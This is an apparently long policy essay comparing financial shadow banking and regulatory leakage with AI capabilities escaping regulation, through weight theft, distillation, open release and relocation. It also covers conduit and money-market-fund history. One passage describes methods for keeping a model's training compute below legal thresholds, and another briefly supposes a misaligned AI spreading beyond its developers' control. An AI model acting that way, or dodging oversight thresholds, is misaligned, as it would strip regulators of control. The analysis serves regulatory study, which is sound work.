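# Where the shadow banking analogy fails for AI capabilities that escape regulation

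## Why escape from AI rules is compared with shadow banking

Shadow banking is bank-like lending, funded by short-term borrowing, that takes place outside the rules and protections that apply to banks. The sector grew large before the financial crisis of 2007–09, mostly without supervisors noticing, and parts of it collapsed during the crisis. Some writers on AI policy take that history as a warning now that governments are writing rules for advanced artificial intelligence. They argue that if the rules cover only some firms and models, the risky capabilities will turn up in the others. The comparison is persuasive, but it depends partly on features of finance that AI may not share.

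### Banks and shadow banks

A bank borrows short and lends long. Here is a very small one:

| What the bank owns | | How the bank pays for it | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $5 | Deposits, repayable on demand | $92 |
| Mortgages, due over 30 years | $95 | Owners' money (capital) | $8 |

The deposits are runnable liabilities, which are debts that their holders can cash in at short notice. A depositor who fears that others will withdraw therefore has a reason to withdraw first. In an ordinary week, few depositors want their money and $5 of cash is plenty. If many ask at once, the bank must quickly sell mortgages for whatever buyers will pay, and a loss of about 8.5% on the mortgages uses up the owners' money. This can happen even if every borrower would have repaid.

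Economists call the practice maturity transformation. It makes credit cheaper but is fragile. *Shadow Banking* (Pozsar, Adrian and colleagues, 2010) explains that governments chose to protect banks from this fragility because bank failures can do great damage to the wider economy. Deposit insurance removes most depositors' reason to run, and the central bank acts as lender of last resort, lending against good collateral in a panic when nobody else will. In return, banks accept supervision, minimum levels of capital and rules about how much cash they hold.

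Shadow banks do the same kind of business without explicit access to either protection. Kodres, in *Shadow Banking*, traces the name to a 2007 speech by the economist Paul McCulley, who was describing American firms that borrowed in the money markets and bought longer-term assets. The group includes money market funds, finance companies and the conduits that banks set up to hold loans off their own books. Officials now prefer the term "non-bank financial intermediation". The older phrase has never had a settled meaning, and Labat Moles (2026), in *Disentangling the "Shadow Banking" Metaphor*, found twenty-one different senses of it in the fifty most cited publications on the subject.

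Under one of the competing definitions, from *What Is Shadow Banking* (Claessens and Ratnovski, 2014), shadow banking is all financial activity, apart from traditional banking, that needs a private or public backstop to operate. A backstop is any standing arrangement that limits the damage after a failure, such as a lender of last resort. A copied AI model needs no backstop to run, so anyone who accepts this definition should be wary of comparing escape from AI rules with shadow banking.

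The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities across countries, measures the size of the sector every year. For 2024, the FSB (2025) put all non-bank financial assets at $256.8 trillion, or 51% of the world total. That figure includes pension funds and insurers, most of which do nothing like the little bank above. The FSB's narrow measure, which covers only entities whose lending may carry bank-like risks, came to $76.3 trillion, up 12% in a year. Kodres gives $34.2 trillion for a similar measure at the end of 2015. The two measures differ a little in coverage, but the bank-like part of the sector roughly doubled in those nine years, even though its risks were already widely known.

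### Where AI rules draw the line

An AI model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The weights of a hosted model stay on servers that its provider controls or contracts for, and customers use the model over a network. Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model.

The regulatory perimeter is the legal line between the firms, products or models that a set of rules covers and those it does not. Most AI rules so far have drawn it by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports for models above 10^26. Compute is a stand-in for capability because, as *Domestic frontier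 AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains, governments often learn what a model can do only after it is trained or even released. Lawmakers can also define the covered models by criteria besides compute. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, combined a compute threshold with a training cost above $100 million and also covered copies and fine-tuned versions. Rules can also cover developers rather than particular models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest as an illustration a law for any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. A government could also name the firms directly.

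Leakage, in finance or AI, means that regulated activity or capability appears outside the perimeter, whether by moving, by copying or by independent development. For AI there are five main routes:

- A developer publishes the weights. In 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned a restricted capability into a public download.
- Someone steals the weights, or the methods behind them. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a firm that guards a powerful algorithmic secret badly and loses it to a foreign adversary, which then builds strong models of its own.
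- A rival uses distillation, training its model on the outputs of a better one so that it acquires some of the same abilities.
- A developer elsewhere gets there independently. The time between a capability first appearing in a closed model and an open-weight model matching it is the lag.
- A firm relocates to a country with looser rules.

Of the ways AI capabilities escape regulation, only relocation closely resembles banking business moving elsewhere. After a theft or distillation, the regulated firm still has everything it had before, and independent development may involve no contact with that firm. Independent development also gets cheaper over time, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation that a given capability requires. The compute threshold in the statute stays fixed, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats this growing mismatch as the most widely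 discussed structural threat to compute rules.

A capability can also fall below a regulatory threshold while staying with the same developer. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes several techniques for doing this. Reusing an existing model, for example by distillation, can cut training compute by up to about a factor of ten. The EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so a model that would need 5 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch might need only 5 × 10^24, half the threshold. Another technique uses more compute to produce each answer and less for training. The paper estimates that increasing the compute per answer by a factor of a hundred to a thousand usually allows training compute to be cut by a factor of about a hundred. This would be prohibitively expensive for a mass market, but it might suit someone who needs only a few very good answers. *Beyond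 Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU threshold, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging code, and finds that none of them attaches any duty to the compute used to produce answers.

### The case for the comparison

Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, observed that effective regulation, the kind that "actually bites", puts the firms it covers at a disadvantage to those just outside it, and business then moves outside. This mechanism has little to do with banks as such, so it should also apply to AI. A laboratory that has to test a model for months, report on it and refuse certain requests has costs that an uncovered competitor avoids, and customers who dislike the refusals have a reason to look elsewhere.

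The category that triggers a rule is also rarely what makes an activity dangerous. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Regulatory Perimeter Problem in Market-Based Finance*, economist Gustavo Pessoa argues that regulators still organise their rules mainly around types of institution, while risk arises from activities that cut across banks, funds and dealers. After 2008, banks became safer, but some borrowing and lending moved to places where bank supervisors could see less of it. AI thresholds have the same weakness. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what should draw scrutiny and what officials can measure. Any gap between the two lets developers stay below the threshold while the capability grows.

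The strongest part of the parallel may be that regulators lose sight of the activity. Kodres writes that in the years before the crisis, almost every step between the making of a home loan and the sale of a security based on it took place outside regulators' direct view. When the crisis came, it was often unclear who owed what to whom. Even after the reforms, the FSB still reports severe limits in the data on private credit, a fast-growing form of lending by funds and other non-banks. An AI regulator that relied on reports from covered developers would know at least as little about everyone else.

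*Regulatory governance of the digital economy* (Paech and Cohen, 2026), published by the OECD, is the fullest official treatment of these lessons. It uses case studies from the 2008 crisis and from digital finance to identify six challenges for regulators: firms know more than their supervisors; systemic risk is hard to recognise; rules need to adapt; the timing of intervention locks in what follows; rules may not achieve their purpose; and countries must coordinate. Paech and Cohen judge most of these challenges to be harder in the digital economy, where technology changes faster and algorithms are opaque.

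Philipp Paech, the legal scholar who led the work, summarizes it for an Oxford law blog in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*. He wants governments to create reporting duties in advance, because before 2008 a shadow sector of some $60 trillion had performed bank-like functions almost entirely out of view. He also wants rules to treat activities with the same function and risks alike, whatever their legal form. He thinks AI is the harder case in one respect, because financial supervisors could agree after 2008 that they wanted stability, whereas governments disagree about what digital regulation is for.

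These arguments are persuasive about what regulators know, how quickly they can act and how far their authority reaches, but much less informative about the AI capabilities that escape regulation. The OECD paper covers the whole digital economy, and its six challenges would apply about as well to a social media platform as to stolen model weights.

Even in finance, leakage does not show that the rules were a mistake. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Unintended Consequences of Banking Regulations* (2022) reviews economic models of the trade-off. In one of them, by Begenau and Landvoigt, tighter capital requirements enlarge the shadow sector and make it somewhat riskier, but risk at regulated banks falls by much more, and the system as a whole becomes more stable. Although this result comes from a calibrated model and depends on what the model includes, it suggests that a rule can reduce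 overall risk even when some activity escapes it.

### Mehta's translation of the bank rules

The most detailed attempt to adapt bank regulation to AI is *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a July 2026 paper by Pranav Mehta, a researcher at the MATS programme in Berkeley. Mehta looks for an AI counterpart to each of six mechanisms in Basel III, the international bank standards that followed the 2008 crisis. His proposal covers the systems that AI laboratories use internally, which are often their most capable and among the least regulated.

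| Basel III mechanism | What it does for banks | Mehta's counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted capital buffers | Riskier assets require more capital | Riskier deployments require more safety testing and independent audit |
| Tiers for systemically important banks | Stricter rules for banks whose failure would threaten the system | Strictest rules for leading laboratories and major computing providers |
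| Counter-cyclical buffers | Buffers rise during credit booms | Controls tighten when capabilities surge |
| Pillar 3 disclosure | Banks publish risk information in a standard form | Laboratories publish computing use, safety results and incident counts |
| Living wills | Banks plan in advance for their own failure | Laboratories plan in advance for shutting down or retiring a dangerous model |
| Technical capacity at the central bank | Supervisors can check banks' figures themselves | A government unit with its own machine-learning experts checks laboratories' claims |

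The buffers need something to measure. Mehta's main yardstick, Effective Compute-at-Risk, is a product of three factors:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A and R each run from 0 to 1. A rises with the model's autonomy, and R rises with the share of other systems and users that the model could affect if it went wrong. Suppose a model has C = 10^26, A = 0.5 and, because only a few researchers use it, R = 0.02. Its score is 10^24. If the laboratory then connects the model to many of its products and R rises to 0.4, the score increases twentyfold to 2 × 10^25 with no further training. Mehta adds a small minimum for R so that a very capable model in a sealed environment does not count as harmless.

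This improves on a bare compute threshold because the score depends on how people use the model. But it assumes that someone inside the perimeter controls R. Once the weights are published or stolen, the laboratory cannot lower R by changing its own deployment.

Mehta expects leakage, with uneven adoption creating regulatory havens and strict rules driving some work underground, which he calls shadow AI. His remedies include baseline standards shared by the US, the EU and a third major jurisdiction, and a perimeter that moves with the frontier so that firms gain less by staying just below a fixed threshold. He also expects firms inside the perimeter to game the rules, as banks do when they choose favourable assumptions to shrink their measured risk. Basel limits this by requiring a bank's own figure to be at least 72.5% of the figure from a standard method, and Mehta would use standard scoring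 tables in the same way. He leaves developers who refuse to comply, and rogue actors, for later work. That is reasonable for a pilot among willing laboratories, but it leaves out many of the people who would receive a leaked capability.

He is candid about where the analogy breaks, and names four places.

When a bank sells a mortgage to a fund, the mortgage moves from the bank's books to the fund's and cash moves the other way, so a supervisor with good enough data could follow it. AI capability is not conserved in this way. Copying a model takes nothing away from the original, so there is, as Mehta puts it, "no accounting identity to audit".

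A bank's lenders can charge more or withdraw their money as they grow nervous, but Mehta sees no way for a laboratory's counterparties to continuously reprice the danger it poses. This contrast is probably weaker than it sounds, because the price signal in finance came late. Kodres describes shadow banks that disclosed little about what their assets were worth, and investors who took fright only once the crisis was under way.

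AI also changes faster than finance. Mehta puts AI capability cycles at weeks to quarters, compared with several years for a credit cycle, which leaves supervisors less time for judgement. This is a difference of degree, since financial innovation also moved faster than regulation.

AI has no lender of last resort. When buffers fail in finance, central banks can flood the system with money. If a misaligned AI system (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) spreads beyond their control, Mehta sees no equivalent tool, so more depends on precautions. His argument covers only this kind of backstop, and whether another arrangement could do part of the job is a more open question.

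Mehta also anticipates the harsher criticism that he has imported the ratios and tiers of bank regulation without the conditions that make them work, and so offers false assurance. He replies that he borrows the function of each mechanism, not its form, and that pilot exercises should test the measurements before anyone relies on them. This is a fair defence of the design, but it does not support the prediction that leakage in AI will follow the same course as in finance, because that prediction depends on the missing conditions.

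### Four questions for any case of leakage

Whether the missing conditions matter depends on the case, and four questions help to find out.

A loan, a whole firm, a file of model weights, or just the knowledge that something is possible can move outside regulation. Whether a regulator could follow it, even with perfect reporting from regulated firms, depends on which of these has moved.

Recalling an AI model means ending its use after it has become available. The provider of a hosted model can cut off access at its own servers, but nobody has a comparable way to stop people from using weights they have already downloaded. Loans are easier to bring back because they fall due.

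In a banking panic, the central bank can step in if it is willing to lend to the institution in trouble. For AI, those who might step in include the provider, a government, an insurer, and defenders who have had a head start, meaning they could use a capability before it was generally available.

Financial harm spreads largely through contracts and prices. The FSB's *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025) describes three main links between banks and non-banks: non-banks' deposits at banks, banks' loans and other credit to non-banks, and non-banks' holdings of securities issued by banks. Forced sales also spread losses by lowering the value of similar assets that others hold. By contrast, someone who misuses a leaked AI model can harm people who have no contract with its developer and have never heard of it, and the model's other users have no deposits in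 it that they might rush to withdraw.

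## Bank lending outside the capital rules: what moved and who took the losses

By July 2007, vehicles called conduits had borrowed about $1.3 trillion to buy loans and securities. Banks had set up most of them, largely because holding the same assets on their own books would have required far more capital. Conduits are a useful first case because there are records of both what moved outside the capital rules and who took the losses.

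### How a conduit worked

Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied nearly every conduit that operated between 2001 and 2009. A typical conduit was a separate company that a bank, its sponsor, set up solely to buy and hold financial assets. It bought loans and highly rated securities with three to five years to run. It paid for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt secured on those assets and mostly due within 30 days, and it repaid old paper by selling new paper. Like a bank, the conduit funded longer-term assets with short-term debt, which is called maturity transformation, but it had no depositors or deposit insurance.

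The buyers were mainly money market funds, which wanted very safe assets. They trusted the paper because the sponsor guaranteed it, and the wording of the guarantee determined how much capital the sponsor had to hold.

Under a credit guarantee, the bank paid off maturing paper whatever had happened to the assets, and regulators reasonably treated this like owning the loans. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank paid only if the assets were not in default, so in principle investors carried the risk of default. In practice, the contracts defined default by slow indicators, such as a downgrade below investment grade or a rise in the share of borrowers behind on their payments. Paper with a few weeks to run almost always matured before that happened, so a nervous investor could decline to renew and collect the full amount from the bank.

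At the start of 2007, liquidity guarantees covered about 61% of conduit paper and credit guarantees covered 13%. The rest had weaker protection. Some conduits could postpone repayment, usually by up to 60 days, which gave the assets more time to default before the paper came due. Others, known as structured investment vehicles, also sold longer-term debt that no bank guaranteed.

The standard capital requirement was 8%, which gives these figures for $100 of ordinary loans:

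| Where the loans are | Capital the bank needs |
|---|---|
| On the bank's own books | $8.00 |
| In a conduit with a credit guarantee | $8.00 |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, US, before July 2004 | Nothing |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, US, from July 2004 | $0.80 |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, European banks on the Basel II standard method | $1.60 |
| In any conduit, Spain and Portugal | $8.00 |

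Under the US rule of 2004, $8 of capital could support $100 of loans on the bank's books or $1,000 of loans in a conduit. A 1% loss on the $1,000 would be $10, more than all the capital behind it. The real saving in capital was slightly smaller than the table shows, because most conduits had a credit guarantee on 5–10% of their assets, and that part needed capital at the full rate.

The $0.80 charge was an increase, yet the market grew faster once it was in force. Banks had feared the full $8 charge. The energy company Enron had used similar vehicles to hide its debts, and after it went bankrupt in 2001, the US accounting standards board began a review and eventually ordered banks to put conduits on their balance sheets, which could have brought the full charge. The market did not grow from late 2001 to late 2004. In July 2004, bank regulators permanently exempted conduit assets from the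 main capital calculation and set the $0.80 charge on guarantees. Paper that commercial banks backed with liquidity guarantees then grew from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007.

US banks also faced a cruder requirement, a minimum ratio of capital to total assets, which they got around by keeping conduits off their balance sheets. Accounting rules allowed this if someone else bore the conduit's expected loss, meaning the probability of default multiplied by the loss if default occurred. This amount was tiny because defaults had been rare. Banks sold outside investors notes that would absorb it, and one industry estimate put those notes at 0.1% of conduit assets. The banks' guarantees still exposed them to nearly all other losses.

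Conduits had thin margins and were worth having only because of the exemption from capital rules. Deutsche Bank reported fees of €6 million on conduit commitments of €6.3 billion, or about 10 cents per $100. Acharya and colleagues assume that shareholders expect a return about 5 percentage points higher than lenders do, so funding $8 of every $100 with capital costs an extra 40 cents. A sponsor holding full capital would therefore have lost 30 cents on every $100.

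Banks might also have had other reasons to sponsor conduits, such as customers who wanted loans. To test this, Acharya and colleagues compared 126 large US and European banks over 2000–2006. Banks with less equity relative to their total assets sponsored more commercial paper with liquidity guarantees. An equity ratio one standard deviation lower went with conduit exposure that was higher by about 40% of the average. The equity ratio had no such relationship with credit guarantees, which protected investors just as well but saved no capital. Spanish and Portuguese banks, which could save no capital with either kind of guarantee, sponsored no conduits.

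However, the official ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, which regulators policed, did not significantly predict conduit use. Acharya and colleagues reply that conduits kept this ratio high, so a bank short of capital would not look short. That is plausible, but the same argument could explain away almost any result on that measure, so the contrast between the two guarantees is better evidence.

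### The run of August 2007

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest rate on overnight conduit paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's benchmark rate. Holders could run on this paper by not renewing it, and many did. The amount outstanding fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December.

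Conduits with the weaker guarantees lost the most funding. Those with liquidity guarantees did not do measurably worse than those with credit guarantees. Investors evidently saw little difference between these two kinds of guarantee, although the capital rules treated them very differently.

When investors left, the sponsor had to pay them at face value and take over assets that nobody else would buy at that price. Acharya and colleagues traced what happened to each conduit up to the end of 2008. No conduit with a credit or liquidity guarantee defaulted on its paper. Conduits that could postpone repayment defaulted on 7.4% of such paper, and structured investment vehicles defaulted on 16.6% of theirs. Across the whole market, holders of 97.5% of the paper got all their money back. The true share may be higher, because the researchers counted a conduit as defaulting unless they found a statement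 that investors had received their money.

Nobody published the losses on the assets themselves, so the study works from two assumed rates:

| Assumed loss on conduit assets | Sponsors lose | Outside investors lose |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $68 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 15% | $204 billion | $5.2 billion |

The estimated total losses depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. State Street, one large sponsor, reported a loss equal to about 23% of its conduit assets, but many conduits held safer assets. The split between sponsors and outside investors is more reliable because it is based on the record of which conduits defaulted. Sponsors lost about $40 for every $1 that outside investors lost.

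Stock investors quickly reached a similar view. Over the three days around 9 August, shares in a bank whose conduits were as large as its equity, as Citigroup's roughly were, returned about 1.1 percentage points less than shares in a comparable bank with no conduits. In the seven months before August, conduit exposure had made no measurable difference to share prices. Some smaller sponsors were far more exposed than Citigroup. Sachsen Landesbank, a German regional bank, had sponsored $12.5 billion of paper on $1.3 billion of capital. It could not honour its guarantees and needed a public rescue on 17 August, eight days after the run began.

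Legal ownership of the loans and the short-term funding had moved outside the regulatory perimeter, while most of the risk had stayed with banks inside it. This made the crisis worse, because losses in lightly regulated vehicles fell on the institutions that the capital rules were meant to keep safe. But it also gave regulators an easy way to reach the conduits without any authority over them. The guarantee was a contract signed by a supervised bank, and a full capital charge on it would probably have been enough. Acharya and colleagues think that 8% would not have covered every possible loss but would most likely have discouraged banks from setting up conduits at all.

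Someone who downloads an open-weight model has no such contract with its developer, who has not promised to take the model back. A charge on the developer after release does not change what the user can do with the model. The conduit remedy could therefore apply to AI only before release, or where a copy still depends on a regulated firm.

### How much lending reappears elsewhere

The evidence on conduits shows where the risk went, but not how much a tighter rule reduces lending overall. Measuring that requires a rule that tightened for some lenders but not for their competitors.

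From the 1990s until the 2008 financial crisis, UK regulators set a separate capital requirement for each bank and changed it over time, while most countries applied the same 8% minimum to every bank. The UK requirements ranged from 8% to 23%. In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) used these changes to study how banks and their competitors responded between 1998 and 2007.

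Such a study can go wrong in two obvious ways. First, a regulator might raise a bank's requirement because its loans are going bad, and the bad loans, rather than the requirement, could be why it lends less. Aiyar and colleagues argue that the UK regulator instead based its decisions mainly on a bank's organisation, systems and reporting. Second, lending might fall because customers want fewer loans. To allow for this, Aiyar and colleagues tracked employment growth in the parts of the economy each bank lent to.

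The competitors outside the rule were branches of foreign banks. A foreign bank's UK subsidiary had to follow UK capital requirements, but a branch followed its home country's requirement, which was typically 8%. Branches made up 173 of the 277 banks in the sample. When UK requirements rose, UK-regulated banks lent less and the branches lent more, offsetting about one-third of the initial fall in lending.

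The one-third estimate covers only lending that moved to the branches, which were still supervised banks but under a different set of rules. It leaves out any companies that could not get a bank loan and instead sold bonds or borrowed from abroad. Total leakage was therefore probably somewhat above one-third, though Aiyar and colleagues expect local lenders to be the closest substitute, since most business loans depend on local knowledge and on detailed contracts that someone has to monitor.

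In the US mortgage market, the competitors were true shadow banks. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*, report that the shadow banks' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. To find out why, they compared how lending changed in areas more and less affected by four added burdens on traditional banks, so that national trends would cancel out. The burdens were capital requirements, rules on the rights to service mortgages, lawsuits over past mortgages, and a change of supervisor after one federal agency closed.

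Banks retreated most where regulatory burdens were heaviest, and shadow banks partly filled the gap. Using a model of the market, Buchak and colleagues attribute roughly 60% of shadow bank growth to regulation and 30% to technology. An earlier draft, described in Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'*, put the figures at up to 55% and 35%, so the split depends on modelling choices. But technology clearly played a part, and some of the growth would have happened without any new rule. Online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than other lenders and still grew very fast, apparently because borrowers liked the service.

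Dávila and Walther (2024), in *Corrective Regulation with Imperfect Instruments*, convert these results into something closer to a leakage rate. If banks must hold one percentage point more capital, their mortgage lending falls by about 5.4% and shadow banks' mortgage lending rises by about 4.0%. Banks and shadow banks each make about half of US home loans, so shadow banks replace about three-quarters of the lost bank lending.

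South Korea may have had even more leakage. Lee, Lee and Paluszynski (2023), in *Capital Regulation and Shadow Finance*, matched individual firms to their lenders and found that the arrival of Basel III coincided with a 25% fall in credit from regulated banks and a similar rise in credit from non-banks. Other things may have changed at the same time, so this is weaker evidence of causation than the British result.

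| Setting | Lenders outside the rule | Lost bank lending that reappeared |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 1998–2007 (Aiyar and colleagues) | Branches of foreign banks | About one-third |
| US home loans (Dávila and Walther, from Buchak and colleagues) | Shadow banks | About three-quarters |
| South Korea, Basel III (Lee and colleagues) | Non-bank lenders | Possibly nearly all |

The type of loan probably explains part of the range. A newcomer can easily make standard US mortgages because it can sell them soon afterwards, whereas a loan to a small British manufacturer has no such ready buyer. According to Chicago Booth, online mortgage lenders rely almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that back much of the market. These lenders were outside the bank capital rules, but they still needed institutions that the government could influence.

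The size of the initial effect is also uncertain. A later paper by Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, first called *The Limits of Shadow Banks*, finds that capital requirements affect lending much less than disruptions, such as large central bank bond purchases, to the market where lenders sell their loans. A high leakage rate matters less if the rule had little effect on lending in the first place.

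### The best rule when some lenders are outside it

If a regulator could cover everyone, the standard advice would be simple. Each lender should face a charge, or an equally strict limit, that matches the harm its lending does to other people. When some lenders are out of reach, Dávila and Walther show that the best rule for the others needs a correction. In its simplest form:

T = H − L × S

T is how strict the rule should be for each unit of activity inside the perimeter. H is the harm one such unit does to others, and S is the harm from one unit outside. L is the leakage rate, the number of units that appear outside for each unit the rule removes inside.

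Suppose a dollar of bank lending does 10 cents of harm and a dollar of shadow lending does the same. At the British leakage rate of about 0.3, the best charge is 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 7 cents. At the American rate of about 0.75, it is 2.5 cents. If shadow lending is also 1.5 times as harmful as bank lending, the best charge at the American rate is 10 − 0.75 × 15, or about −1 cent. A negative charge means the regulator should encourage lending to stay inside the perimeter, where each dollar does less harm.

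Leakage can also justify a stricter rule. This happens when the activity the regulator cannot control shrinks along with the activity it can, which makes L negative. Dávila and Walther find an example inside a single bank. Capital rules limit how much a bank borrows per dollar of assets but not how many assets it buys. When the borrowing limit tightens, the bank also lends less in total. If it was lending too much, the reduction is a second benefit and justifies a tighter limit than the harm from borrowing alone would.

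For US mortgages, they conclude that tightening bank rules a little is worthwhile unless banks are already severely over-regulated or shadow banks do more harm per loan. The margin is narrow, because if only the volume of lending is considered, a leakage rate of about 0.75 means that tightening is no longer worthwhile once a shadow bank loan is about 1.3 times as harmful as a bank loan. Probably no one can measure relative harm that precisely.

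Extending regulation to shadow banks would also help, but less than it seems. Some lending would return to banks, whose rules the regulator had kept lenient to limit how much lending moved to shadow banks. Those rules would be too lenient for the returning loans, at least until the regulator tightened them.

The equation treats H and S as fixed numbers. Much of the disagreement among economists is about how they change when the rule does.

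Plantin (2014) makes the best-known case for looser rules in *Shadow Banking and Bank Capital Regulation*. In his model, people use claims on banks as money, so a bank's failure disrupts trade between people who had no say in its decisions. Banks ignore this cost and borrow too much, which a capital requirement corrects. But a bank can also secretly sell further claims on its loans to a money market fund. Unlike the bank, the fund cannot tell good loans from bad, so it pays a low price. The low price deters some banks. Those that still sell must transfer more risk for every dollar they raise, and that risk ends up in fund shares, which people also use as money.

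The regulator then has two reasonable options. It can tighten the requirement, which makes some banks very safe but drives others further into the shadow market. Or it can relax the requirement until secret deals are no longer worthwhile, which brings the business back into view. Plantin finds that relaxing may well be better, especially if funds have little reason to fear being sold bad loans, because a tight rule then pushes a lot of business out of sight. His result assumes that the regulator can't see these deals, which fits the conduits poorly, since regulators knew about the guarantees and wrote the 2004 exemption for them.

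Bengui and Bianchi (2022), in *Macroprudential policy with leakages*, study a country whose borrowers can damage one another in a crisis, because heavy borrowing by some makes prices move against all of them. When the government restrains the borrowers it can reach, the others borrow more. This weakens the rule, but it also makes the whole economy more fragile, so each remaining unit of regulated debt does more damage, and H in the equation goes up. That is a reason to restrict regulated borrowers more tightly, which competes with the usual reason to go easier on them. In the paper's simulations, a policy that takes leakage into account still makes crises considerably less of a threat.

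Tighter capital rules for banks can also limit the harm from each unit of lending outside the rules. This is one reason why *Financial Regulation in a Quantitative Model of the Modern Banking System*, by Begenau and Landvoigt, finds a net gain in stability even though the shadow sector grows. Deposit insurance lets banks borrow cheaply whatever risks they take, and shadow banks have to compete with them. Tighter capital rules remove much of that subsidy, so shadow banks are under less pressure to take risks, which partly offsets the effect of their heavier borrowing.

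None of these models shows whether leakage in general calls for tighter or looser rules. Loosening makes most sense where regulated firms can secretly move business somewhere more dangerous and would bring it back if the rule were milder. Tightening makes more sense where unregulated firms would stay in the market whatever the rule, and where their presence makes what regulated firms do more dangerous.

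### Moving and copying

Suppose a rule removes 100 units of bank lending and 30 reappear as shadow lending, which is close to the British estimate. Total lending falls by 70 units. If each unit of shadow lending is twice as harmful as a unit of bank lending, those 30 units do as much harm as 60 units of bank lending, so total harm still falls by the equivalent of 40 units. The rule would increase total harm only if shadow lending were more than three times as harmful as bank lending.

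Copying has different arithmetic. Here a unit of capability means that one holder is able to do something a regulator worries about:

| | Inside the perimeter | Outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending before the rule | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Lending after the rule | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Capability before copying | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Capability after one copy | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Capability after two copies | 100 | 200 | 300 |

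The leakage rate L has no meaning in the last two rows because it is the amount that appears outside divided by the amount the rule removed inside, and copying removes nothing. To use the equation for AI, a regulator has to ask how much capability would have existed outside under a different rule, which depends on whether the copy already exists.

Until a model has been copied, capability outside the rules may depend on the model inside them. Thieves cannot steal weights that nobody has trained, and a rival cannot distill a model it cannot reach. A rule that stops a developer from training a dangerous model, or makes it guard the weights properly, may therefore also prevent copies. Suppose each such model does 10 units of harm in its developer's hands and would on average lead to two copies that do 10 units each. L is then −2, and the equation gives 10 + 2 × 10 = 30 units, three times the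 harm from the developer's own use. This is a stronger case for stricter rules inside the perimeter than anything in the lending data. It does not apply to a developer elsewhere who would have built the same capability independently. For that developer, L is about zero, or positive if the rule also sends it talent and customers.

Once copies of a model exist, the lending arithmetic still works for users, because users move. If the provider of the hosted model refuses 100 harmful requests and 30 of the people who made them switch to a copy, 70 harmful uses are gone. But people who would never have asked the provider can also use the copy, so harmful use outside could exceed the 100 requests that the rule stopped. Plantin's remedy of milder rules would therefore only partly work. It might bring some users back to the hosted model, where the provider can see what they are doing, but everyone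 else could still use the copies.

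## Money market funds in 2008 and 2020: run, rescue and new rules

Money market funds, which held about a third of the conduits' paper, suffered a run a year after the conduits did. These funds pool investors' cash and lend it for short periods to governments, banks and companies. Investors can withdraw on any business day, and in 2008 they expected a share to be worth exactly $1, so many treated the funds like bank accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, limited what the funds could buy, but the funds had no deposit insurance, no bank-style capital and no routine access to central bank loans.

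### How a run works

A bank's capital absorbs the first losses on its loans. In a money market fund the investors bear any loss themselves, and how much each of them loses can depend on who leaves first. Suppose a fund has issued 100 shares, each redeemable at $1, and a borrower's default has left it with $99 of assets:

| Shares already redeemed at $1 | Assets left | Shares left | Value of each remaining share |
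|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $99 | 100 | 99 cents |
| 50 | $49 | 50 | 98 cents |
| 90 | $9 | 10 | 90 cents |
| 99 | Nothing | 1 | Nothing |

If all investors shared the loss equally, each would lose one cent a share, and hardly anyone would panic. But everyone who redeems at $1 leaves their one-cent loss to those who stay. So an investor who thinks the original loss is trivial should still redeem if she expects the others to.

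In 2008, a fund could keep paying $1 a share as long as its assets were worth at least 99.5 cents a share. Falling below that level is known as breaking the buck. The half-cent margin gave little protection against a run. A fund with 100 shares and $99.60 in assets could pay $1 a share, but 50 redemptions at that price would be enough to break the buck, because the remaining shares would be worth only 99.2 cents each.

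A run does not even need a loss to start it. Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, showed this with a model in which every investment is perfectly safe. Each depositor puts in one unit, which the bank invests in a long project. The project returns R units if the bank lets it finish, but only the original unit if the bank stops it halfway. Some depositors will turn out to need their money early, and nobody knows in advance who. The bank therefore offers a kind of insurance: anyone may withdraw halfway through and receive r, which is a little more than one unit. It pays people in the order they arrive until it runs out. If a fraction f of depositors withdraw early, each of those who wait receives:

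R × (1 − r × f) / (1 − f)

Take 100 depositors, with R = 2 and r = 1.2. If only the 25 who need cash withdraw, they receive 30 units. The other 70 units double to 140, so each of the 75 patient depositors gets about 1.87, more than the 1.2 from withdrawing early. If all 100 try to withdraw, the bank must stop every project, and its 100 units are enough to pay only about 83 people. The rest get nothing, as would anyone who had waited. The tipping point in this example is two-thirds, so a patient depositor who expects more than that share of the others to withdraw should also withdraw, and one who expects a smaller share should wait.

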